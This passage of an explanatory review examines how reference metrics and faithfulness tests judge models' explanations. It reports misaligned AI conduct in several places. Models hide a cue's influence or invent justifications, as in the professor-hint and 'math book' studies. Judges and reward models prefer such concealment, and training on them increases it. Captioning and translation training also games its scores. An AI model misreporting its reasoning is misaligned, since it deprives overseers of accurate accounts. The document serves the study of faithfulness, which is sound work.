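LLaMA's answers became much more similar to ChatGPT's. Their single-word overlap with ChatGPT's answers rose from 19.5 to 42.5, compared with 49.2 between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

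In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Each answer has an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation's is completely wrong. The imitation's layout and technical terms would still raise its similarity score.

Some of the added similarity was a real improvement, since the original LLaMA often didn't follow instructions. Imitation could also transfer knowledge if the training examples were close enough to the test. After training on 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA reached 27%. Similarity in style and similarity in content can therefore rise together, but style can also become more similar while content becomes less so. Neither an overlap score nor the crowd workers' ratings distinguished between these cases.

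### Training on the score

So far, the scores have only compared texts that models had already written. Researchers can also train a model to raise its score. Such training probably made COMET less accurate in the 2025 translation contest.

Caption models provide the clearest evidence. The usual method lets a model write captions, scores them with CIDEr and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, before and after such training. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, where "faithful" means true to the image, did the same for larger models. They also used photographs containing kinds of objects that the models had not met in caption training. (Captioning papers use a rescaled CIDEr that can exceed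 100.)

| Model and photographs | CIDEr, before and after | Captions with an absent object, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FC, familiar | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| TopDown, familiar | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| VinVL Base, familiar | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| VinVL Base, unfamiliar | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2% → 32.1% |
| OFA Large, familiar | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |
| OFA Large, unfamiliar | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2% → 12.4% |

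CIDEr rose in every row, but the captions became more accurate in only two. One photograph shows a green garbage can with an orange face on it. Before the training, VinVL described a container with a face painted on it, and afterwards one with a picture of a dog. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training encourages models to add details that would often match a reference, even when the image doesn't support them. They attribute the milder effect in OFA Large to better pre-training.

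The choice of training score also affects how people judge a model's output. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016, *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*) trained a caption model on the sum of SPICE and CIDEr. Raters strongly preferred its captions to those of the same model trained on the standard metrics or trained the ordinary way, to predict the words of human captions.

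BLEURT is another example from translation. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports that training a system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score but lowered its BLEU, which is computed from the same references, on all three major datasets tested. In some cases the new translations were better, with improved word order or fewer omissions, but in others BLEURT changed sharply when a rare word appeared, even though the quality was about the same. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses such training to find a metric's weaknesses, since a system trained to raise the score will discover outputs that exploit them.

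Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that training on BLEU works surprisingly well for teaching models to follow general instructions. They first tested how often BLEU picked the answer users had preferred in about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. Always picking the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. BLEU matched it over 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% of the time with five references from different models. A reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences, matched it 76.7% of the time.

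BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a very small model, it fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

Chang and colleagues then had a model write eight answers to each prompt, scored each answer with BLEU and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks, with another language model as the judge:

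| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| Learning to reproduce the references | 40.0 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 |

BLEU also did better on an automatic check of factual claims. On two of three question sets, the model trained with BLEU was more factual than the models trained with the reward model or directly on the references. On the third, it was about level with the reward-model one. This is hard to explain if BLEU rewards only style. In one of the examples, two answers give the world population in 2000, and the correct one scores higher partly because it matches the reference on "6.1 billion".

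After training, the model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which occurs in fewer than 1% of the references, so the training didn't simply make the model sound like the references either. Chang and colleagues think the training amplified a habit the model already had.

The contrast with ChatGPT's imitators probably has to do with how the models learn. A model trained to reproduce a reference may have to state facts it hasn't learned. Training with BLEU as the reward instead scores answers the model can already write, and an answer with the right number tends to score higher.

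It is less clear that this would work for explanations. Chang and colleagues got their best agreement when the references came from models stronger than most of those they were scoring, whereas crowd workers rated the human references in e-SNLI below a model's explanations as early as 2020. Chang and colleagues' result also doesn't validate BLEU as a measure of the trained model, because they showed the improvement with benchmarks, a check of facts and a comparison by two human annotators. Anyone who trains a model to match human explanations would also need a test that wasn't used in the training.

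## Does a human-written reference carry information about the model?

Better metrics and better references could fix most of the faults described so far. But suppose a metric ignored style, recognised every paraphrase and gave full marks exactly when a candidate stated the annotator's reason. It still could not establish faithfulness, because it would compare only two texts.

### Three premises

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process that produced the answer.
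2. A reference score depends only on the candidate and on a text about why the label is right.
3. Two models can give the same answer and the same explanation for different reasons.

Two such models get the same score for their shared explanation, even if it is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other.

The first premise is just the definition of faithfulness. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) likewise distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. A correct explanation is a sound argument for the true label, while a faithful one accurately describes how the model decided.

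The second premise follows from how people write references. The e-SNLI annotators were explaining the correct label, and for contradictions they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, which steered them towards reasons that connect the two sentences. This makes sense for explaining the label, but the annotators had finished by 2018, so their texts cannot depend on how any later model works. The references can, however, influence a model that learns from them.

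Two models can work differently and still give the same answer and explanation, though this is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many studies of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But that assumption is about predictions in general, and a reference score covers one input at a time. The two guitar models agree on the original pair but disagree when the premise describes a silent, empty stage.

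Gururangan and colleagues point out that cues like "nobody" don't make any particular example incorrect. "Nobody is playing music" contradicts the premise for the reason the annotator gave, and the word "nobody" also predicts the label. No annotator would write down some other cues, because they are so unlike human reasons. For example, half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, so "the hypothesis is long" could be a faithful explanation of a model's answer.

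Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases, and in 68% of the cases it had originally got right. Picking at random among four options would have preserved about 25%. A person explaining one of these answers would naturally refer to the question, which this model often didn't need. (That doesn't prove the model ignored the question when it had one.)

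Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clearer example. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one path in the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. A teacher's reference explanation would describe the same method, so the model's explanation would get an excellent score whether or not the model had carried the 1. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, so it can't completely rule out some hidden carrying.

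### Honesty can lower the score

In the guitar case, a faithful explanation from the model that reacts to "nobody" costs that model its entire score:

| Model | Explanation | Faithful? | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the sentences | A: "The woman playing guitar is playing music." | Yes | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Reacts to "nobody" | A: "The woman playing guitar is playing music." | No | 0.81 | 0.86 |
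| Reacts to "nobody" | B: "The hypothesis contains the word nobody." | Yes | 0 | 0 |

This model loses points because it discloses the shortcut. It uses the same shortcut in the middle row, where it scores as well as the model that compares the sentences, so the low score is not a penalty for having a bad reason.

Over a whole test set, this can rank an unfaithful model above a faithful one. As an invented example, suppose two models each compare the sentences in 60% of pairs and react to a cue in the other 40%, and every pair is scored like the guitar example. A model that always reports its real reason averages 0.49 on BLEU-4. A model that always writes the sensible explanation averages 0.81, although 40% of its explanations misstate what it did.

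Even one model's score can change while its reasons stay the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different explanations for the same input. If the model that reacts to "nobody" wrote A on one run and B on the next, its score would drop from 0.81 to 0.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's rules

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't evaluate faithfulness by asking people how good explanations are, because people's judgments measure plausibility. They say people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For similar reasons, people can't provide the correct answers needed to train a faithfulness metric.

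This proves slightly less than it seems to, because an engineer who trained a model to react to "nobody" could judge candidate B correctly, and the model's users might still need the explanation. But the engineer would be relying on knowledge of the model, which the e-SNLI annotators didn't have.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want evaluations to avoid correct labels supplied by people. A wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one, and relying on correct labels brings in people's ideas about what the model should do. Using reference explanations breaks both rules, since people write them to justify the correct label.

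For example, if the stage were silent and empty, candidate B would show an engineer why the model wrongly answered "contradiction", while the reference would explain why the hypothesis is true. Luo and colleagues report that several studies treat explanations of wrong predictions as invalid.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Comparing the highlights with human rationales would probably be misleading too. Annotators rarely mark punctuation, so the highlights would match theirs better on right answers, and the score would seem to detect good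 explanations.

Anyone who reads a reference score as a measure of faithfulness in effect assumes that a model with the right answer also has a sensible reason. Camburu finds this assumption in several tests of explanation methods, for example that an accurate sentiment classifier must rely on words that express the sentiment. She considers such tests unreliable. She describes a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A human reference would have pointed to the religious content.

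### How a score could still be informative

The three-premise argument relies on a single counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves warn against rejecting a method on that basis. The argument shows that a reference score can't guarantee faithfulness, but the score could still be useful as evidence of faithfulness without measuring it directly.

A mathematics teacher's worked solution contains no information about any student, but a student whose written working matches it probably solved the problem that way, because someone who had copied only the final answer could rarely produce the working. The match is no longer evidence if the whole class has memorised the teacher's solution.

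Similarly, if models that reason like people also explain like people, and other models don't, then a human-like explanation is evidence that the model reasons like people. Ju and colleagues accept a version of this for attribution methods, which score each input word for its influence on the answer, for example by deleting the word and measuring the change. Many of these methods never use human annotations, so if their output resembles what annotators marked, the resemblance can come from the model's own reasoning. They add that a mismatch with the annotators doesn't count against an explanation, because if a model relies on absurd cues, a faithful explanation will look absurd.

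Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Let *q* be the share of answers that a model reaches by the human reason. Let *a* be the chance that it writes a human-like explanation when it used that reason, and *b* the chance that it writes one when it didn't. The probability that a human-like explanation is true of the model is then

$$P(\text{human reason} \mid \text{human-like explanation}) = \frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

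Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, with the invented values *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3. The model reaches 500 answers by the human reason and writes human-like explanations for 450 of them. It reaches the other 500 in some other way and writes human-like explanations for 150 of them. So 450 of the 600 human-like explanations, or 75%, are true of the model. If *b* is also 0.9, 450 out of 900 are true, or 50%, which is what we would have guessed without reading any explanations.

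The same calculation for other invented values, with *a* fixed at 0.9, gives:

| Share of answers reached by the human reason (*q*) | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

How much evidence the score provides depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. In the last column the ratio is 1, so the result always equals *q*. The 0.80 at the bottom of that column is high only because the model usually uses the human reason, and does not show that the score works. To show that a score is informative, researchers have to show that high-scoring explanations are faithful more often than explanations in general.

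Low scores are harder to interpret. In the example with *b* = 0.3, 400 explanations are not human-like, and 350 of these accompany answers that the model reached without reasoning like a person. If all 350 give the real cause, then 87.5% of the low-scoring explanations are faithful, compared with 75% of the high-scoring ones. The low-scoring group has the higher percentage as long as more than 300 of the 350 give the real cause. So even when a high score is good evidence that the model reasoned like a person, a low score can be better evidence that its explanation is faithful.

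### What is *b* in practice?

In one e-SNLI experiment, a network was trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, so it could not have compared the two sentences. Only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, so *b* was low, about 0.07 if we count correct explanations as human-like. A separate network, also given only the hypothesis, got 66 of the same 100 labels right. Camburu takes this result as evidence that models with correct explanations are more reliable than models that only get the labels right.

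But *b* was low because that network lacked the premise, which a current language model would have. A more capable model can also more easily write the explanation a human would give, whether or not it reached its answer that way.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give some idea of how much *b* can vary. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and selected the cases where this made a model switch to D. In these cases, the cue was very probably part of the real reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the influence of the professor's opinion in 59% of them. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks that training, did so in 7%.

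If every explanation that leaves out the professor sounds like a human one, *b* is 0.41 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3. With *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9 as before, a human-like explanation would be true of DeepSeek-R1 69% of the time and of DeepSeek-V3 49% of the time. The difference between the models matters more than the exact figures, because these values of *b* are probably too high. The switched answers were usually wrong, and an explanation of a wrong answer is unlikely to match a reference.

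The rate also varied with the cue. When a black square marked the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its influence only 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model mentioned the reply's influence very rarely, if at all. A researcher therefore can't measure *b* for one shortcut and assume it holds for others.

### Training on human explanations

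A reference score is informative only if a model's explanations already vary with its real reasons, and training on human references weakens that connection. Camburu trained the answer-first e-SNLI network to minimise

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

with α = 0.6. The first term measures errors in the label, and the second measures how poorly the network predicts the words of the annotator's explanation. Neither compares the explanation with what caused the label. A network that minimised the second term perfectly would write the annotator's explanation for every pair, including those where it reacted to "nobody". Both *a* and *b* would then be 1, and the score would be as high as possible while carrying no information about the network's reasons.

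If this training also led the model to use the reasons it learns to write, *q* would rise, but Camburu's results show little sign of this. The network trained with explanations got 83.96% of SNLI labels right, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained without them. On SICK-E and MultiNLI, two other inference datasets where some of SNLI's shortcuts should fail, the network trained with explanations was ahead by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. This isn't a strong test, because MultiNLI contains some of the same cues and the networks were small, and larger models may benefit more.

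Language models learn from human explanations even if nobody trains them on e-SNLI, because their training text is full of people explaining things. Anthropic suggests that one reason for the mismatch in the addition example is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help. Self-explanations therefore don't meet the condition that made agreement informative for Ju and colleagues, which was that the method never used human explanations.

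So *b* will tend to move towards *a*, though it need not reach it. Training could also reward honest reports, and DeepSeek-R1's results show that explanations can carry information about the real cause. We would have to measure whether human-like explanations are more faithful.

### Embedding metrics and language-model judges

Replacing BLEU with BERTScore or BLEURT doesn't affect the argument, since both still compute a score from two texts. They are better at detecting human-like explanations, but this helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, 75% of the 600 human-like explanations were true of the model. If BLEU detects half of them, and detection doesn't depend on the model's real reason, it detects 225 true explanations and 75 false ones, so 75% are still true. A metric that detects all 600 gives a larger sample, but each match is no stronger as evidence that the explanation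 is true.

Reducing false matches does help. If a metric also gives high scores to 20% of the 400 explanations that are not human-like, only 66% of high-scoring explanations truthfully give the human reason, down from 75%. A better metric can restore the 75%, but can't exceed it if the true and false human-like explanations read alike.

A language-model judge has the same limitation, even though it may have far more information. A judge with information about SNLI might flag that a model may have relied on "nobody", but it would give sentence A the same assessment whichever model wrote it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reward models can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards, because they have access only to the generated text.

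Judges can also penalise honesty. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses in which one admitted the cue's influence and the other hid it. In one pair, both responses gave the same wrong answer about an ancient culture, but GPT-4o gave 0 to the one that openly deferred to the professor in the cue and 9 to the one that invented a historical justification. Across all the models and cues tested, GPT-4o strongly preferred the responses that hid the cue's influence.

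Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what happens when such scores guide training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. Access to the solutions raised the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged using them differed by less than 2 points. A reward model gave correct answers lower scores if the response admitted to using the book.

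Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on the reward models' preferences, both in this task and in one where a person's occupation could bias the choice of a pronoun. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the answers more after training, while the model's admissions of using it increased by less or became rarer. The reward models had no reference explanation, but adding an ordinary human one wouldn't have helped, because it would contain nothing about whether the model had used the book.

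Information about the model did help. Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution in the book with an unrelated one and ran the model again to see whether its answer changed. When they included this result in the reward model's input, the trained model wrote fewer misleading explanations. The reward model was now scoring the text together with evidence of what had caused the answer, so the second premise no longer applied.

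### When the reference depends on the model

The argument also fails if the reference comes from studying the model. Suppose an engineer tests both guitar models on changed premises and writes a separate reference for each. For the model that reacts to "nobody", the reference is "the hypothesis contains the word nobody". With the same BLEU formula, candidate B scores 1 and candidate A scores 0. For the model that compares the sentences, the engineer keeps the annotator's sentence, and A still scores 0.81. The score can now distinguish the two models even when both write A, provided the engineer has understood them correctly.

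## Tests of faithfulness that query the model

The engineer had to change the premise and see what each guitar model answered before writing a separate reference for each one. Researchers have turned experiments like this into tests that run on thousands of examples and don't require anyone to understand the model first. If these tests work, they provide the independent measure of faithfulness needed to check reference scores.

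### Insertion tests

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the insertion test, which adds words to the input. If the model's answer changes, the test checks whether the new explanation mentions the added words, since they are the only difference between the two inputs.

Suppose the guitar premise comes with the hypothesis "A woman is playing music", and the model that reacts to "nobody" answers "entailment". The test adds "nobody knows" to the end of the hypothesis. The correct answer is now "neutral", but the model switches to "contradiction". If it explains that songs played on stage are famous, it fails the test, because the explanation contains none of the added words. The explanation "The hypothesis contains the word nobody" passes. So does "nobody knows the song, so she can't be playing it", even though the reasoning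 is bad and doesn't mention the shortcut.

In one of Atanasova and colleagues' e-SNLI examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". Their model predicted "neutral". When they inserted "blue" before "suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

Atanasova and colleagues trained a small network to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. For 31% to 37% of e-SNLI test pairs, depending on the model, they found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation. On two commonsense datasets the figure was 43% to 59%. An example counts if even one insertion does this, so the figures tend to grow as researchers try more insertions, and they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An insertion could also shift the model's attention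 to another part of the input, which would then be the real cause of the changed answer. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but didn't check.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out two further problems with the test. A model that copies its whole input into every explanation can never fail, because the copy includes the inserted text. The test also ignores large changes in probability that don't change the answer. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts because it changes the answer, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% is ignored.

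They therefore measure how far all the probabilities move, using the total variation distance between the model's predictions before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\,|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

If inserting "nobody knows" changes the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, the distance is 0.88. Inserting "electric" before "guitar" might give a distance of 0.01. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. A model scores well only if its explanations include the inserted words that affected its prediction and omit those that didn't, so copying everything no longer helps.

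The two versions can disagree about the same explanations. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining:

| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions left unmentioned | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 70% | 0.17 |

The explanations on ECQA are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention uninfluential insertions nearly as often as influential ones. They still score as the most faithful on the original test.

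When a researcher has the model's answers but not its probabilities, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes correlating mentions with whether the answer changed. This simpler score, phi-CCT, predicts most of the variation in the original correlation.

Insertion tests also become less informative as insertions change fewer of a model's answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the score is 1 minus the share of all examples where the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the insertion. If 5% of answers change, even a model that never mentions an insertion scores at least 0.95.

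Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that language models can change their answers after trivial edits, such as the removal of a comma. If removing a comma changed 5% of answers and inserting a word changed 20%, up to a quarter of the changes after inserting a word might have nothing to do with the word's meaning. It would be unfair to fault an explanation for not mentioning the word in those cases. A study could at least measure this problem by including meaningless edits as a control. Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry that edited text is unnatural and that models behave differently on it. Siegel and colleagues used a language model to discard the 80% of insertions that made the least sense, but they acknowledge that some odd sentences remained.

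### Training models to pass the test

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turns the insertion test into a training signal. A model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its answer, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In the guitar case, the model would earn the reward by mentioning "nobody" and by not mentioning "electric". The method uses no human explanations, and the right behaviour differs from model to model.

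They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Before training, phi-CCT was close to zero. Afterwards it was 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints. Half of the insertions in the test data had changed the answer. If a model also mentions half of them, a phi-CCT of 0.66 means its choice to mention or omit an insertion is right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores were as high as 0.69 on datasets not used in training.

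Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary supervised training to teach the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed its answer. It learned this fairly well, but its explanations still tended to state that the inserted word had no effect. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to other kinds. Llama reached only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen3 showed no such transfer. So the models may mostly have learned to report one kind of added text. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions changed the answer, and they never updated those labels. As they point out, part of the gain could come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. They ruled out copying, since explanations didn't repeat more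 of the prompt after training, although they did become shorter.

### Counterfactuals that the model writes

A researcher can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. In a test by Madsen and colleagues, the model answers a question and then edits the input as little as possible so that its answer would change. It answers the edited question in a new session, because in the original one it might change its answer just to comply with the request. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree, changes the degree to computer science, and then accepts the edited résumé.

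The flip rate is the share of these counterfactuals that do change the model's answer. With *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to the input *x*, and *x*′ for the edited input:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of counterfactuals where } f(x')\neq f(x)}{\text{number of counterfactuals}}$$

Suppose the model that reacts to "nobody" proposes changing the premise to "The stage is silent and empty". It would still answer "contradiction", so the edit fails. It should fail, because it wrongly implies that the premise mattered. Changing "Nobody" to "Somebody" would succeed, but it would also succeed for the model that compares the sentences, so a changed answer doesn't show which of the two reasons a model has.

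Madsen and colleagues check two other kinds of explanation in a similar way. The model either lists the words it needed for its answer or blanks them out itself. If the explanation is faithful, the model should be unable to answer without those words. Which kind of explanation worked best depended on the model. On film reviews, it was counterfactuals for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral and blanking out for Falcon 40B. They warn that a failure is less informative than a success, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) relies mainly on the same checks.

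Herrewijnen and colleagues think that blanking out words is an unsuitable test for language models, because a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every emotional word is removed. But they concede that this result can also count against the explanation. If a model names certain words as the reason for its answer and gives the same answer without them, something is wrong with the explanation. Their worry about text written by the model itself is harder to dismiss, since such text may contain patterns that the model recognises and responds to.

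Larger models have higher flip rates. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and e-SNLI. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

A model can achieve a high flip rate, though, by rewriting far more than necessary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that frontier models asked for a counterfactual flipped their answers almost every time, but with edits that were far from minimal. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they usually changed too little, and the answer stayed the same. A patient who learns that a blood pressure of 110 would have meant "low risk" doesn't learn much if 139 would have been enough. So studies need to report edit size along with the flip rate. In Kalyvas and colleagues'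 study, the edited texts did stay close to the originals.

### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer, who can be a person or another language model, predict the model's answers. In the simplest version, the observer predicts the model's answer to the same input that the explanation is about, with and without seeing the explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy.

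An explanation can help someone predict the model's answer merely by leaking it. "The two sentences contradict each other" lets anyone predict "contradiction" but gives no reason for it. In e-SNLI, almost every explanation leaks, because the phrasing usually reveals the label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* splits explanations into those that reveal the answer on their own and those that don't, computes the gain in prediction accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains. Suppose that 900 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while 100 don't leak and lower it by 10. The plain average is a gain of 26 points, but the adjusted score is 10.

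Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoid the problem by having observers predict answers to other inputs. They measure simulation precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{related inputs where the model's answer matches the prediction}}{\text{related inputs for which the explanation implies an answer}}$$

For the guitar case, keep the hypothesis "Nobody is playing music" and try two new premises. An observer who takes explanation A at its word expects the model to check whether someone is making music:

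| Model | Explanation | "A man plays piano in a bar" | "The stage is silent and empty" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the sentences | A | predicted correctly | predicted correctly | 1 |
| Reacts to "nobody" | A | predicted correctly | predicted wrongly | 0.5 |
| Reacts to "nobody" | B | predicted correctly | predicted correctly | 1 |

BLEU gave the first two rows the same score and the third row zero. Precision gives both faithful explanations a score of 1, but it gives the unfaithful one a lower score only because of the premise about the silent stage. If every new premise had been like the one about the piano, all three rows would have scored 1, so the result depends heavily on the choice of related inputs.

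Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers. In one failure, GPT-4's explanation for why a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca was that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. To check the measure, they also had a model generate explanations for answers it had rejected. Precision was 38% for these explanations, compared with 83% for the model's normal ones. The two kinds of explanation are easy to tell apart, but the measure could still have failed to separate them.

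Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the idea to longer texts. An observer can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so they checked whether the summary contained the details that the explanation implied. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

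### The 2026 results

High precision doesn't prove that the explanation was what helped. Someone who knows only that a model answered "contradiction" for the guitar might guess the same for the piano. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore also measures accuracy without the explanation, and divides the gain by the most that accuracy could have risen:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

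If observers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 10/30, or a third.

The study covers 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of related questions. Most of the questions come from tables of real data about patients, employees or bank customers. For example, a model might have to judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the related question describes another patient from the same table who differs in at most two respects. Because both patients are real, this answers the objection about unnatural inputs fairly well. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

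The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. The average normalised gain was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents (6.0%). Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this for two models by asking every question many times. An observer who always predicted the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so randomness explains about a third of the shortfall for Qwen3 and a seventh for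 Gemma 3.

A more awkward result comes from swapping explanations between models. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Explained models | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
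| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation achieved about nine tenths of the gain. That explanation can only be a guess at the first model's reasons, and it probably works because these models weigh the facts about a patient in similar ways. A good normalised gain therefore shows that an explanation fits how the model behaves, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was reporting on itself.

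### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces a measure called CC-SHAP. It calculates how much each input word contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To find the value for "nobody", the method hides various combinations of the other words and records how much the probability of the answer changes when "nobody" is added back. The value is a weighted average of those changes. The method then does the same for the probability of each word in the explanation and averages the results. After scaling, each input word has one number for the answer and one for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between these two lists of numbers, and it ranges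 from −1 to 1.

Here are invented contributions for the model that reacts to "nobody":

| | "guitar" | "music" | "nobody" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "contradiction" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | |
| Explanation A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Explanation B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.995 |

This correctly separates A from B. But CC-SHAP doesn't check what the explanation states. The explanation "The word nobody played no part in my answer" would also depend heavily on the word "nobody", so it could score well despite being false.

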